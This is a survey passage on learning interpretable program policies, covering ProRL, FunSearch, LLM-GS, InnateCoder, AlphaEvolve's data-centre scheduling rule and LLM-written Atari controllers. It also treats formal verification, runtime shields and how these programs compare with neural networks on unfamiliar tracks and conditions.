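*Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) extends direct search to programs with constants. Its method, ProRL, learns programs for job-shop scheduling, in which each job is a series of operations on particular machines and the aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. The program chooses among five rules that factories already use, such as "shortest processing time first". Its conditions use weighted sums of five summary figures, including the share of machines that are free. ProRL randomly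 alters the program's structure to produce several variants, tunes the constants of each by Bayesian optimisation, and keeps the best.

Hu and colleagues tested ProRL on two standard sets of scheduling problems covering 16 sizes. Its schedules took 1% to 16% longer than the best known ones. Those from a neural network choosing among the same rules took 7% to 25% longer and were worse at every size. ProRL trained on 100 practice schedules beat a network trained on 10,000. No reward arrives until a schedule is complete, which makes it hard to assess the network's individual decisions, while ProRL needs only the final total. CP-SAT, a conventional solver given an hour per problem, beat ProRL at every size except the largest, which had 100 jobs and 20 machines.

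ProRL trained a new program for each problem, so these results don't show how well a program would handle a new set of jobs. The paper doesn't compare ProRL with programs copied from a network.

Hu and colleagues limit programs to a depth of 4 because large programs are hard to understand. They also bound how much expected return a depth limit can lose. At depth d, the best program's expected return falls short of the best possible policy's by at most a constant times cᵈ, where c is between 0 and 1. If c is 0.5, each extra level halves the bound. The proof assumes that every condition shrinks the range of states by at least the factor c, and it doesn't establish whether the search will find the best program. Even a program of depth 4 could be hard to read, since four full levels of conditions would contain 15 weighted sums with six constants each, or 90 numbers. Hu and colleagues recommend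 choosing the depth to suit the task.

### A transformer that writes programs

Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, also learn from a collection of programs, but without searching a space of vectors. They treat writing a program as a reinforcement-learning task. The state is an unfinished program, each action fills in one part according to the grammar, and the reward is the return the finished program earns in Karel. They train a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, on LEAPS's 50,000 random programs to choose the actions. Its input includes the return still to be earned, so it can associate different choices with different returns.

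On the six original Karel tasks, the transformer's best programs scored higher than LEAPS's on four, the same on one and lower on one. It tried between 28 and 63 different programs per task, while LEAPS tried between 295 and 30,278. Krishnan and colleagues conclude that their method is much more sample-efficient, but these counts seem to exclude the programs run for training. The transformer learns from returns, which presumably required running the training programs on each task. LEAPS's autoencoder doesn't require this. The paper doesn't report the spread of the transformer's scores or compare it with hill climbing, the baseline that had already matched or beaten LEAPS. The paper's chess strategies come from a separate system that learns logical rules from beginners' moves.

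### Which methods still use a black box

Hill climbing over Karel programs and ProRL use no neural network at any stage. An engineer can list every program the search accepted, with its return, and see why each replaced the one before. This makes training much less opaque than when a network guides the search.

LEAPS and the transformer don't use a neural policy for the task, but uninterpretable networks still determine which programs the search considers. DiPRL replaces the policy in PPO with a program and keeps the rest of the algorithm, so a network probably still estimates returns during training. In all three cases, the finished program runs without a network. Qiu and Zhu's maze program, by contrast, calls neural networks every time the ant takes a step. It is learned without an oracle, but less of its behavior can be inspected than that of a VIPER tree, which is copied from one.

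## Can a language model write the program instead?

A large language model, trained on vast amounts of text and code, can write a controller directly. Unlike a neural oracle, which outputs only actions, it generates whole programs, drawing on what people have written about similar problems. It hasn't been trained on the task itself, so some of its programs may fail, and each one is run in the environment to measure its return. The model or a conventional search then revises the best programs, and the final one runs without the model.

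Having a language model write the program removes the loss from copying, because there is no neural policy to copy. A search gap can remain, since the model may never generate the best program the programming language allows.

### How FunSearch evolves a program

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, describes FunSearch, a clear example of the loop. They built it for mathematics and algorithm design, but one of their test problems, online bin packing, works like a small control task. Items arrive one at a time, and a rule must put each into a bin with enough room before the next one appears. The goal is to use as few bins as possible. The state is the size of the item and the room left in each bin, and the action is the choice of bin.

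The user supplies an evaluator, which scores a program on practice problems, and a skeleton, which fixes everything except one function. For bin packing, the skeleton finds the bins with enough room, calls the function to score them, and puts the item in the bin with the highest score. FunSearch changes only the scoring function, so the skeleton serves as a sketch. The search starts from "best fit", a standard rule that picks the bin with the least room to spare.

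In each round, FunSearch draws two programs from a database of earlier ones, favouring high scores and short programs, and puts them in a prompt with the worse one first. It labels them version 0 and version 1 and adds the opening line of version 2. The language model continues the pattern by writing version 2. The evaluator then runs the new program and stores it with its score, unless the program takes too long, uses too much memory or gives an invalid answer.

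The database holds several separate populations, called islands, to keep the programs varied. From time to time, FunSearch empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of a top program from a surviving island. The published results took about a million samples from a fast model rather than a more capable one. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe the model used little knowledge of the problem and served mainly as a source of varied, syntactically valid programs with an occasional good idea.

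One of the bin-packing rules that FunSearch found is short enough to work through by hand. For an item of size s and a bin with room b, the score is

1000 − b(b − s)

For the bin with the least room, the rule multiplies this score by s and then subtracts (b − s)⁴, so it uses the tightest bin only when the fit is very close. Suppose an item has size 30 and two bins have room for 42 and 60. The roomier bin scores 1000 − 60 × 30 = −800. The tighter one starts at 1000 − 42 × 12 = 496, which becomes 14,880 after multiplying by 30 and −5,856 after subtracting 12⁴. The item therefore goes into the roomier bin. Best fit would have chosen the tighter one and left a gap of 12 that might never be filled. If the tighter bin had room for 32 instead, its score would be 28,064 and the item would go there.

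The table shows how many more bins each rule used than a theoretical minimum. "First fit" takes the first bin with enough room.

| Test problems | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 (fewest items) | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR4 (most items) | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

The rule for the OR problems was trained only on problems the size of OR1, but its advantage grew on larger ones. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say that the method works best with a fast evaluator, a score that reflects small improvements, and a skeleton with one isolated part to evolve. For a control task, a simulator usually provides the fast evaluator. A score that reflects small improvements is harder to provide when reward arrives only at the end of a long sequence of correct actions.

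### Starting a search from the model's programs

Hill climbing over Karel programs, the simple search that matched or beat LEAPS, can take tens of millions of program runs because it starts with random code. LLM-GS, introduced in *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), uses a language model only at the start, when GPT-4 writes the initial programs from a description of the task.

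Karel's language is rare in a model's training data, so GPT-4 often breaks its rules. Liu and colleagues ask GPT-4 for programs in a restricted form of Python and convert them to Karel, with GPT-4's own Karel translation as a backup. The table gives the share of valid programs with each approach and the return of the best program before any search, averaged over eight runs.

| Task | Valid, written in Karel | Valid, via Python | Best return, via Python |
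|---|---|---|---|
| Climb stairs | 45% | 89% | 1.00 |
| Visit four corners | 93% | 94% | 1.00 |
| Clean house | 76% | 85% | 0.29 |
| DoorKey | 76% | 95% | 0.63 |
| Seeder | 88% | 75% | 0.90 |
| Snake | 30% | 99% | 0.09 |

GPT-4 could solve some tasks without any search, but on Snake almost every program was valid and none was any good. For tasks still unsolved, LLM-GS starts hill climbing from the best programs. It examines few neighbours of each program at first, in case a small repair is enough, and more as the search goes on. The number of neighbours is

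k = 32^(1−r) × 2048^r

where r rises from 0 to 1 as the search uses up its budget. When r is 0.5, k is 256.

Liu and colleagues allowed each method a million programs per task and tested every program from 32 starting states. They ran LLM-GS and ordinary hill climbing with 32 seeds each, and LEAPS and two other methods with five each. LLM-GS solved all six of the original Karel tasks and needed fewer programs than the other methods on almost all of the ten tasks. The clearest gain was on DoorKey, where the key and the goal are in separate rooms. Most of the other methods got stuck at a return of about 0.5, while LLM-GS started near that level and reached a full solution after about 500,000 programs.

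One of GPT-4's programs for DoorKey suggests why. It had a separate stage for each room but moved around the rooms badly. Hill climbing could fix the movement with small edits, while a search from random code would have had to discover the two-stage structure from a reward that gives little information about it. Starting from GPT-4's programs reduces the search, but testing 500,000 programs from 32 starts each still takes 16 million runs, which is practical only in a fast simulator.

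Liu and colleagues also let GPT-4 revise its own DoorKey programs for five rounds, with 32 programs per round. They tried several kinds of feedback, including the returns and a step-by-step record of what the robot did. The programs stopped improving after about two rounds. For that model and task, random edits guided by return worked better than the model's own revisions for finishing a program.

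### Reusing fragments of failed programs

A program that fails as a whole may contain useful parts. *InnateCoder* (Moraes, Sadmine and colleagues, 2025) prompts a language model for 100 or 120 programs and breaks each into all its sub-programs. For example, "if a marker is present, then pick it up and move" yields the whole statement, "pick it up and move", "pick it up", and "move". InnateCoder then runs every sub-program in several hundred recorded states and, when several choose the same actions in all of them, keeps only one.

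The search is again hill climbing, with 1,000 neighbours per step. To make a neighbour, InnateCoder replaces part of the current program with one of these fragments 60% of the time and with random code otherwise. The random code matters because the fragments may not cover everything the language can express.

Moraes and colleagues tested InnateCoder on Karel and on MicroRTS, a strategy game in which players gather resources, train units and fight. To separate the language model's contribution from that of the fragments, one control took its fragments from random programs, and another took them from programs that earlier rounds of the search had found. A third dropped the search and used the best program the model wrote, which did poorly in every experiment. Over 30 seeds, InnateCoder often learned from far fewer games than any of these controls or ordinary hill climbing. In MicroRTS, fragments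 from the other two sources made the search worse than having no fragments at all, so the benefit came from the model's knowledge and not just from reusing code.

Nine of the resulting MicroRTS programs also played against three past competition winners. People wrote two of them, COAC and Mayari, and the third, RAISocketAI, is a neural policy with a larger training budget than InnateCoder's. The table gives win rates on four maps, counting a draw as half a win.

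| Source of fragments | Against COAC | Against Mayari | Against RAISocketAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54% | 71% | 36% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 | 44% | 58% | 70% | 57% |
| Both | 70% | 46% | 73% | 63% |

All the averages are above half, but the individual results vary widely. GPT-4o's fragments led to programs that usually lost to the neural policy, while Llama's led to programs that usually beat it, although Moraes and colleagues found no significant difference between the two models in their main experiment. Each row covers only nine programs, so the table is better evidence that the programs are competitive with the winners than it is for any ranking of the models.

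### A scheduling rule in Google's data centres

The best-known deployed example comes from AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch. It can revise whole files of code instead of one function, and its stronger models need thousands of samples instead of millions. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe how an early version of the system rewrote a rule in Borg, which assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The results below are the company's claims about its own system.

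A machine can run out of memory while its processors are still partly free, or the reverse. The leftover capacity is then stranded, because no new job can use it. For each machine with room for a job, the evolved rule computes

c = processor capacity the job needs ÷ processor capacity free

m = memory the job needs ÷ memory free

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and Borg prefers the machine with the highest score, subject to its other objectives. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free has c = m = 0.5 and scores −3. One with 4 processors and 80 gigabytes free has c = 0.5 and m = 0.1, and scores −5.8. The job would use half of its processors and leave most of its memory with little to run on it. The sum m/c + c/m is smallest when c and m are equal, so the rule favours machines whose free resources match the proportions of the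 job. Between two equally balanced machines it prefers the emptier one: with 20 processors and 80 gigabytes free, the score is −2.2.

Novikov and colleagues scored candidate rules in a simulator that replayed past workloads, then tested the winner on recent workloads that the search had not seen. It beat the rule in use, and Google introduced it across all its data centres. Later measurements showed that it recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the rule had been in production for more than a year. Google DeepMind's update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), doesn't repeat the figure but lists further uses of the system, such as designing rules for which data to drop from a cache.

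According to the white paper, Google chose AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning because the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. The paper gives no figures for the neural alternative, so outsiders can't judge how much performance counted in the decision. The stated reasons are still evidence of what an operator values in a system that must not fail. A bad rule would waste capacity but wouldn't send a job to a machine that couldn't run it, because Borg first filters out those machines and the rule only ranks the rest.

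### Controllers revised between games

Language models were already writing robot code in earlier work, notably *Code as Policies* (2023), which turned a plain-language command into a Python program that called ready-made skills. Work from 2026 uses them to improve controllers from experience. *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the strongest results. Its system receives a list of the objects on the screen, with their positions, sizes and velocities, and a language model writes a Python program that chooses the next action. After each game, the model receives a record of what happened and the score, then revises the program. The system has 20 games to learn from and no demonstrations.

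In Pong, an early program moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and stopped when it was within 8 pixels. The record of the game showed the paddle arriving late. The model changed the target to

ball height + 5 × vertical velocity

and reduced the tolerance to 4 pixels. If the ball is at 100 and moving by 3 pixels per step, the paddle now heads for 115. The score rose from −8 to +18 in the next game, where 21 is the maximum.

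Ahmed and colleagues tested the method on six Atari games against PPO and two other ways of using a language model. ReAct calls the model for every action, and WorldCoder has it write a simulator of the game, which a planner uses before each move. Their method beat both on all six games, and also beat PPO after 100,000 steps of training. With 20 million steps, PPO won on Pong, Breakout and Freeway but lost on Space Invaders, Asterix and Fishing Derby. The method found its final Pong program in about 25,000 steps. That program takes 11 microseconds per decision, compared with 77 for the PPO network and 1.3 seconds for ReAct.

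The comparison calls for caution, partly because each score is the median of the best single games from only three runs, which favors lucky games. Also, a separate program extracts the objects from the screen, as in VIPER's version of Pong. In *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026), a model writes programs that handle more of the problem, working from screenshots and acting every 200 milliseconds. Those programs can call fixed vision services, so reading the code may not explain everything the controller does.

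Revisions often lowered the score, and 72% of the 360 Atari games scored below the best earlier game in the same run. The model always revised its latest program, so the system had to save the best one separately. In the median run, the best program came from the fifth game, but some runs kept improving until the nineteenth. This is more encouraging than the two useful rounds Liu and colleagues saw, though the models, tasks and feedback differ.

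For simulated robots, the language model writes a list of features φ, such as a joint angle or a sine wave that sets the rhythm of a gait. A random search then fits a matrix of weights W, and the controller's action at time t is

W φ(o, t)

where o is the current observation and the result is limited to what the motors can do. The method beat planning with a model-written simulator on nine of ten tasks. On six, it also beat a planner that had the true simulator. Readability suffers, because 30 features and six motors would give 180 weights, and only the features have an obvious meaning.

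Separating a program's structure from its constants also makes it easier to repair. Ahmed and colleagues made eight changes to the physics of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird must flap through gaps between pipes. All three of their controllers survived four of the changes without modification. In the five cases where a controller failed, refitting its constants restored full survival in three and helped in the other two, without calling the language model again. Refitting could not fix reversed gravity, which requires a different program.

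### Long programs and remembered solutions

Generated code can grow too long to read. FunSearch counters this by favouring short programs when it chooses what to show the model, and it evolves at most 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds. Novikov and colleagues suggest having a language model grade each program for simplicity, then using the grade to steer the search or reject programs. One black box would then be grading the readability of another's output, and no one knows whether its grades match what engineers find easy to follow. The scheduling rule is tiny, but it may not be typical, because a company is likely to publish its neatest example. In the Atari experiments, successive revisions mostly added code for new cases.

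A model may also recall a published solution instead of finding one. The best evidence that a model can do more than recall comes from mathematics, where FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions with no three on a line. The largest set known before then had 496, so the model could not have recalled the new one. Control benchmarks rarely allow such a clear test. Liu and colleagues compared GPT-4's release date with the dates when Karel solutions appeared online, questioned the model about them, and concluded that it had not memorised them. Moraes and colleagues argue that a model with memorised solutions should have written good programs unaided, and theirs did not. They add that no MicroRTS programs were online before Llama 3.1's training cut-off, which they give as December 2021. This second argument depends on that date, which seems early for a model released in 2024.

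The language model writes poor programs unaided, which is evidence that it is not recalling whole solutions. It could still be recalling useful fragments, which InnateCoder is designed to exploit. Such recall need not concern an engineer who wants a working, readable controller. But comparing how many games each method needs is unfair when one of them starts with a library of human strategy. Such a method may also do less well on a machine that nobody has written about.

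### Checking code that could do anything

Unlike a decision tree, which can only choose an action, a Python program can loop forever, read files or open a network connection, and nothing in the language keeps it short or clear. LLM-GS and InnateCoder avoid most of these problems by writing the finished policy in a small language, which is also why GPT-4's Karel programs needed so much help. FunSearch uses ordinary Python but has the model write only one function and limits the time and memory it can use. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), which has a model write policies for several agents at once, scans each program for dangerous operations and then runs it for 50 steps to catch crashes, so a fault that first appears after that would pass.

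Scores reveal bad play but not problems the evaluator doesn't measure. In the Atari experiments, every program ran without crashing, and the failures were valid programs that played worse. A controller that scores well by unacceptable means is harder to catch, because the search will keep it. Someone has to read the code, and even the four-line scheduling rule needs careful reading. In it, c and m are labelled "residuals", which suggests leftover capacity, but they are the shares the job would use. The rule also divides by zero if a job needs no processor time, unless other code rules that out.

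Google combines tests with expert review. When AlphaEvolve rewrote low-level code for running a language model, Novikov and colleagues checked each change on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. Chip designers likewise checked a change to a circuit. Review on that scale suits a few valuable programs, but a search that produces thousands of candidates needs a way to decide which ones to review. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) treats budgeting the search, choosing what to deploy and auditing the pool of programs as research questions.

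## What can be proved about the deployed program?

The lap times and game scores reported so far come from test runs, which cover only the situations that happened to arise. Formal verification uses software to search for a mathematical proof that covers every situation meeting stated conditions. This search is usually much easier for a short program than for a network.

### Turning a property into constraints

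To prove a property of the program, an engineer writes constraints (equations and inequalities with unknown quantities) that represent the program, a model of how the environment responds, and the opposite of the property. A solver then looks for values that satisfy all the constraints at once. Any such values are a counterexample, a specific case in which the property fails. If the solver establishes that no such values exist, the property holds in every case that the model allows.

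Suppose a thermostat heats a room whenever the temperature is below 20 degrees. In the model, the temperature rises by 0.5 degrees in each minute of heating and falls by 0.5 in each minute without it. The property is that a room at 20.5 degrees or less will not be above 20.5 a minute later. If T is the temperature now and T′ the temperature in a minute, the constraints are

T ≤ 20.5

T′ > 20.5

either T < 20 and T′ = T + 0.5, or T ≥ 20 and T′ = T − 0.5

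T′ is below 20.5 if the heating is on and at most 20 if it is off. Both results contradict the second constraint, so the constraints have no solution and the property holds. The same argument applies to every later minute, so the room never exceeds 20.5 degrees. Engineers call a set of states like this an inductive invariant. It includes every starting state and no unsafe ones, and the system can never leave it.

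The thermostat has only two cases to check. In a network of ReLU units, each unit can double the number of cases. Verifiers have ways to avoid checking every case, but the problem remains hard in general. Some programs are hard to verify too. No algorithm can settle these questions for every program in a general-purpose language such as Python, which is a reason to keep the policy language small.

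### A proof about the accelerator

Verma and colleagues used verification software to prove a smoothness property of their acceleration program for the Aalborg track. If the absolute values of the recent changes in engine speed add up to less than 0.006, two consecutive outputs differ by less than 0.49.

The program is short enough to check this by hand. Its output can change because the engine speed has changed or because the target has switched between 0.40 and 0.44. The worst case for each term follows.

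- The derivative term depends on the latest change in engine speed. From one step to the next, it can't move by more than the last two changes combined, which is less than 0.006. Multiplied by its constant, this gives 48.79 × 0.006 = 0.2927.
- The proportional term depends on the latest error. The target can move this by 0.04 and the engine speed by up to 0.006, which gives 3.97 × (0.04 + 0.006) = 0.1826.
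- The integral term adds up five errors. A new target moves each of them by 0.04. The sum also gains the newest reading and loses the oldest, and these two differ by less than 0.006. This gives 0.01 × (5 × 0.04 + 0.006) = 0.0021.

The total is about 0.477, which is below 0.49.

The program could actually produce the worst case. Suppose the car is off the centre line and the engine speed has been steady at 0.40, so the output is zero. If the car reaches the centre line just as the engine speed drops to 0.394, the output jumps to 0.477. The pedal runs from 0 to 1, so a program described as smooth can still press it almost halfway down in a single step of about 20 milliseconds. About a third of the jump comes from the switch of target, so an engineer could lower the bound to about 0.317 by using a single target.

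Verma and colleagues proved a similar limit of 0.11 for one of their steering programs. They also proved that the acceleration output lies between −54.53 and 53.03 if the sensor readings stay within their normal ranges. They acknowledge that such bounds are not very useful in TORCS, because the simulator clips the output anyway. None of these proofs includes a model of the car or the track, so they can't show that the car will stay on the road.

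### A Pong player that never loses

Bastani and colleagues included the environment in their proof for the simplified version of Pong. A wall replaces the opponent, and the player loses if the paddle misses the ball at the bottom of the screen. Five numbers describe the state: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle's position.

The proof needs to cover only 40 steps, even though the game can go on forever. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves vertically by at least 1 unit per step, so 40 steps give it time to fall and come back up. If every ball that starts in the upper half returns there within 40 steps, the player never loses, because the same argument applies after each return.

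The tree and the game are both piecewise linear, meaning the states divide into regions and a linear formula gives the next state within each region. Bastani and colleagues wrote out these formulas for each step, added the negation of the property (that a ball starts in the upper half and does not return in time), and passed the result to Z3, a widely used solver.

The 31-node tree had played perfectly in tests, but the solver Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. Bastani and colleagues used the counterexample to find a group of states in which the tree chose a clearly poor action. They added a comparison at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in those states. Lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9 also solved the problem without changing the tree. They ran Z3 again after each repair, and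 it proved in just under five seconds that the repaired player never loses.

The original network did not fail on this counterexample, so the error probably came from copying the network into a tree. Bastani and colleagues could find and remove the tree's fault, but they had no way of knowing whether the network failed somewhere else, because their only evidence about it was the games it had won.

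### Robustness and balance

Bastani and colleagues had no equations for the full Atari version of Pong, so they could not check whether the 769-node tree ever loses. They instead measured its robustness, which doesn't require a model of the game. A policy's robustness in a given state is the largest amount by which every reading can shift without changing the policy's action. For the thermostat at 18 degrees, it is 2 degrees. For a tree, the software looks at each leaf with a different action and finds the distance to the nearest state that leads there. The smallest of these distances is the robustness.

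The calculation took just under 2.9 seconds for each of five random states. Reluplex, then a leading verifier for networks, was much slower on a network trained on the same readings. It took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds for four of the states and didn't finish the fifth within an hour, although it had to find the distance only to within 0.1. Larger trees also take longer to analyse, and plain DAgger's much larger tree took 36 to 40 seconds per state. Robustness means that small errors in the readings won't change the action, but the action may still be wrong.

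The proofs for the cart-pole cover less than the one for simplified Pong. Z3 took 1.5 seconds to prove that the three-node tree keeps the pole close to upright, but only for the first ten steps of a 200-step task. The proof also uses a linear approximation of the physics, which is accurate only while the pole stays nearly vertical.

Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove stability, meaning that the system settles back to its goal state from any state near it. Neither the tree nor the network trained for this task was stable, even though the tree had a perfect score. The score depends only on keeping the pole up, so a controller can score perfectly while the cart and pole keep swinging.

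They then trained another tree to copy a classical controller that calculates its actions from the equations of motion. Each leaf contains a formula instead of a fixed action. To prove the tree stable, they found a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the goal, positive at other nearby states, and always decreasing as the system moves toward the goal. The solver took 3.9 seconds to show that the system settles from any state in which all four readings are within 0.03 of zero. This proof also relies on approximate physics, though the approximation is more accurate than the linear one.

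### What network verifiers can do now

The 2018 timings are out of date. Verma and colleagues believed that no verifier then available could handle their racing network in a reasonable time. The developers of Reluplex, one such verifier, had tested it on networks with up to 300 units per layer, and each of the racing network's three main layers had 600.

Many current verifiers start from a range for each input and calculate the range of values that each unit can produce, layer by layer. If the final range excludes every bad output, the property holds. But the calculated ranges can be too wide. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and a network adds x to 1 − x. The true answer is always 1, but adding the two ranges gives 0 to 2. Splitting the input range at 0.5 and checking each half separately narrows the result to between 0.5 and 1.5, and further splits narrow it more. The best verifiers calculate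 tighter bounds than simple ranges and check many splits at once on graphics processors.

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). Eleven took part in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). The winner, α,β-CROWN, can analyse image-processing networks and transformers as well as simple layered networks. Ladner and colleagues still describe network verification as an open problem.

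That competition mostly concerns single decisions, such as whether a small change to an image can alter its label. Bastani and colleagues' robustness test was of this kind, and a current tool would probably do much better on it than Reluplex did. Verifying a controller over many steps is harder, because each action affects the next state and the ranges can widen at every step.

A separate competition covers networks that control physical systems. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) describes speed-ups of up to ten times in a year. The 2026 competition had four tools and 12 problems. The problems described in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) are still small. In one, a network with five layers of 20 units controls a car's speed, and the tool must show that the car keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead brakes. Sasaki and colleagues say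 that existing methods still can't handle the very large networks used in many real applications, and that reasoning about networks inside physical systems remains a key challenge.

Programs therefore have a smaller advantage over neural networks than in 2018 for questions about a single decision, and a clearer advantage for questions about behaviour over a long time. Even a simple program can still be hard to verify over many steps. The cart-pole tree has two leaves, yet its safety proof covers only ten steps and relies on simplified physics.

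### Program repair and safeguards

Bhupatiraju, Agrawal and Singh (2018), in *Towards Mixed Optimization for Reinforcement Learning with Program Synthesis*, proposed a repeating cycle that extracts a program from a network, repairs it to meet a constraint, trains a new network to imitate the repaired program, and improves that network by reinforcement learning. In a cart-pole trial, they repaired a decision tree by hand, raising its average score from 9 to 104 and then to 200, but a network trained to copy the best tree scored 185. A proof about the repaired program doesn't carry over to a network trained to imitate it, so each cycle would need a new program and a new proof.

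Another option is to keep the network in control and use a verified program as a safeguard, or shield. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) describes a shield that predicts the state that the network's next action would lead to. If that state is inside the program's invariant, the network acts, and otherwise the program does. On a pendulum task, the network alone was unsafe 60 times in 1,000 runs. The shield prevented every failure and intervened 65 times in five million decisions.

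*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) extended the protection to training. Its method, REVEL, adapts PROPEL's cycle so that the program is a shield, which REVEL updates and verifies again as the network learns. Two standard learning algorithms without shields, one of them designed for safety, each broke the safety rules during training in eight of ten tasks. REVEL guarantees that no such violations occur as long as its model of the environment is right, but building shields took most of its training time in eight of the tasks.

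Shielding a network preserves more of its performance than replacing it with a program does. In all 15 of Zhu and colleagues' tasks, the program alone took longer than the shielded network to bring the system to a steady state. On the cart-pole, the program took 1,913 steps on average, compared with 681 for the shielded network. But with a shield, most actions still come from a network that nobody can read.

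The shield's own program may not be easy to read either. Zhu and colleagues' pendulum program has three branches. Each action is a weighted sum of the angle and velocity, but each condition is a polynomial with 13 terms. Solvers handle such polynomials well, but a person would struggle to tell which states satisfy them. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (2024) continues this work with a more efficient method for building shields.

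### What a proof leaves open

A proof about behaviour over time depends on the model of the environment. Zhu and colleagues calculate each new state by assuming the system keeps changing at its current rate for a hundredth of a second, and they warn that this can be inaccurate when the physics is strongly nonlinear. Anderson and colleagues use upper and lower limits on what the environment can do, which is safer because the true behaviour only has to lie between them. But they built these models by hand, and their method assumes the limits never change.

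A change in the environment can make a proof out of date. When Zhu and colleagues lengthened the cart-pole's pole by 0.15 metres, the existing network failed three times in 1,000 runs. Building and verifying a new shield took 239 seconds, much less time than training a new network. However, someone has to notice the change first.

The proofs also assume that the sensor readings are correct. If the racing car's engine-speed sensor sticks at one value, the readings don't change, so the smoothness guarantee still holds even though the program no longer responds to the engine. The robustness result for Atari Pong also doesn't show that the software reading the ball's position from the screen works.

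Rounding creates another gap, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic but computers round their results. Ladner and colleagues note that a counterexample very close to the boundary of a property can appear or disappear depending on how the software performs the calculation. The same can happen when a program runs on a real controller, although a short formula has fewer steps where errors can build up.

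Finally, a proof may establish the wrong property. Never losing is nearly all that matters in simplified Pong, but smooth acceleration is only a very small part of good driving. A program that never pressed the pedal would satisfy the smoothness property. Anderson and colleagues warn that correct safety specifications are hard to write, and that inexpert users may trust a system because of a proof that doesn't cover the danger they have in mind.

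## Do programs cope better than networks with unfamiliar conditions?

A proof covers only the conditions in its model, and a controller in use will eventually encounter others. An out-of-distribution test measures how well a policy performs in conditions that differ systematically from those in training, such as a new race track. From 2018, several papers reported that programs did far better than neural networks in such tests. In 2025, Rajabpour and colleagues re-examined four of those papers and found that networks could often do as well after simple changes to their training.

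### New tracks and blocked sensors

In 2018, Verma and colleagues tested their NDPS programs and networks on tracks not used in their training, with no further training. The programs trained on CG-Speedway-1 finished on CG track 2 and E-Road, and those trained on Aalborg finished on Alpine-2 and Ruudskogen. The networks crashed on all four tracks, after average distances of 1,608 to 3,232 metres. The longest average distance was on Ruudskogen, 42 metres short of a full lap.

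They also simulated faulty sensors by blocking the engine-speed and TrackPos readings at random. With a blocking probability of 50% on CG-Speedway-1, the program drove 1,976 metres before crashing and the network drove 21. On Aalborg, the distances were 1,477 and 71 metres. At 90%, the program drove only 200 metres on the first track and 287 on the second, but the network didn't get beyond 20 on either.

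Verma and colleagues chose these two sensors because the programs depend on them. The published Aalborg programs don't read the other 27, so faults in those could have affected only the network, which reads all 29.

The program may have lasted so long partly because of its steering formula. Suppose a blocked sensor reads zero and the car has been at a TrackPos of 0.1 for some time. When the reading drops to zero, the derivative term becomes 49.98 × 0.1, or about +5, and the wheels turn hard left for one step. When the true reading returns, the term becomes about −5 and the wheels turn hard right for one step. These two false corrections roughly cancel, and the program still gets some true readings to steer by.

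The programs also steered more gently. Over a whole race, the standard deviation of the steering commands was 0.13 for the program and 0.60 for the network on CG-Speedway-1, and 0.25 and 0.90 on Aalborg. Steering runs from −1 to 1, so the network on Aalborg came close to the maximum of 1, which would require spending half the race at full left lock and half at full right. But standard deviation is a crude measure of smoothness, because a driver who flicked the wheel between −0.1 and 0.1 at every step would score only 0.1, much lower than one who turned it slowly from lock to lock.

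### Twenty pairs of tracks

The 2018 transfer results came from only three models. A year later, Verma and colleagues ran a larger test with PROPEL, which trains a network and a program in alternation. They trained on each of five tracks with 25 random seeds and tested the resulting programs and networks on the other four. The table gives median lap times in seconds, with the PROPEL program first and the network second. As before, "crash" means that more than half the seeds failed to finish a lap.

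| Trained on | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | – | 124 / crash | crash / crash | crash / crash | crash / crash |
| E-Road | 102 / 92 | – | crash / crash | crash / crash | crash / crash |
| Aalborg | 201 / 91 | 228 / crash | – | 217 / crash | crash / crash |
| Ruudskogen | 131 / crash | 135 / crash | crash / crash | – | crash / crash |
| Alpine-2 | 222 / crash | 231 / crash | 184 / crash | crash / crash | – |

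Both drivers crashed on 10 of the 20 pairs, and only the program finished on another eight. Both finished on the remaining two, where the network was faster. After training on Aalborg, the network lapped G-Track in less than half the program's time. Neither driver finished on Alpine-2 after training elsewhere, although the 2018 program trained on Aalborg had done so. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that PROPEL's ability to generalise "leaves much room for improvement".

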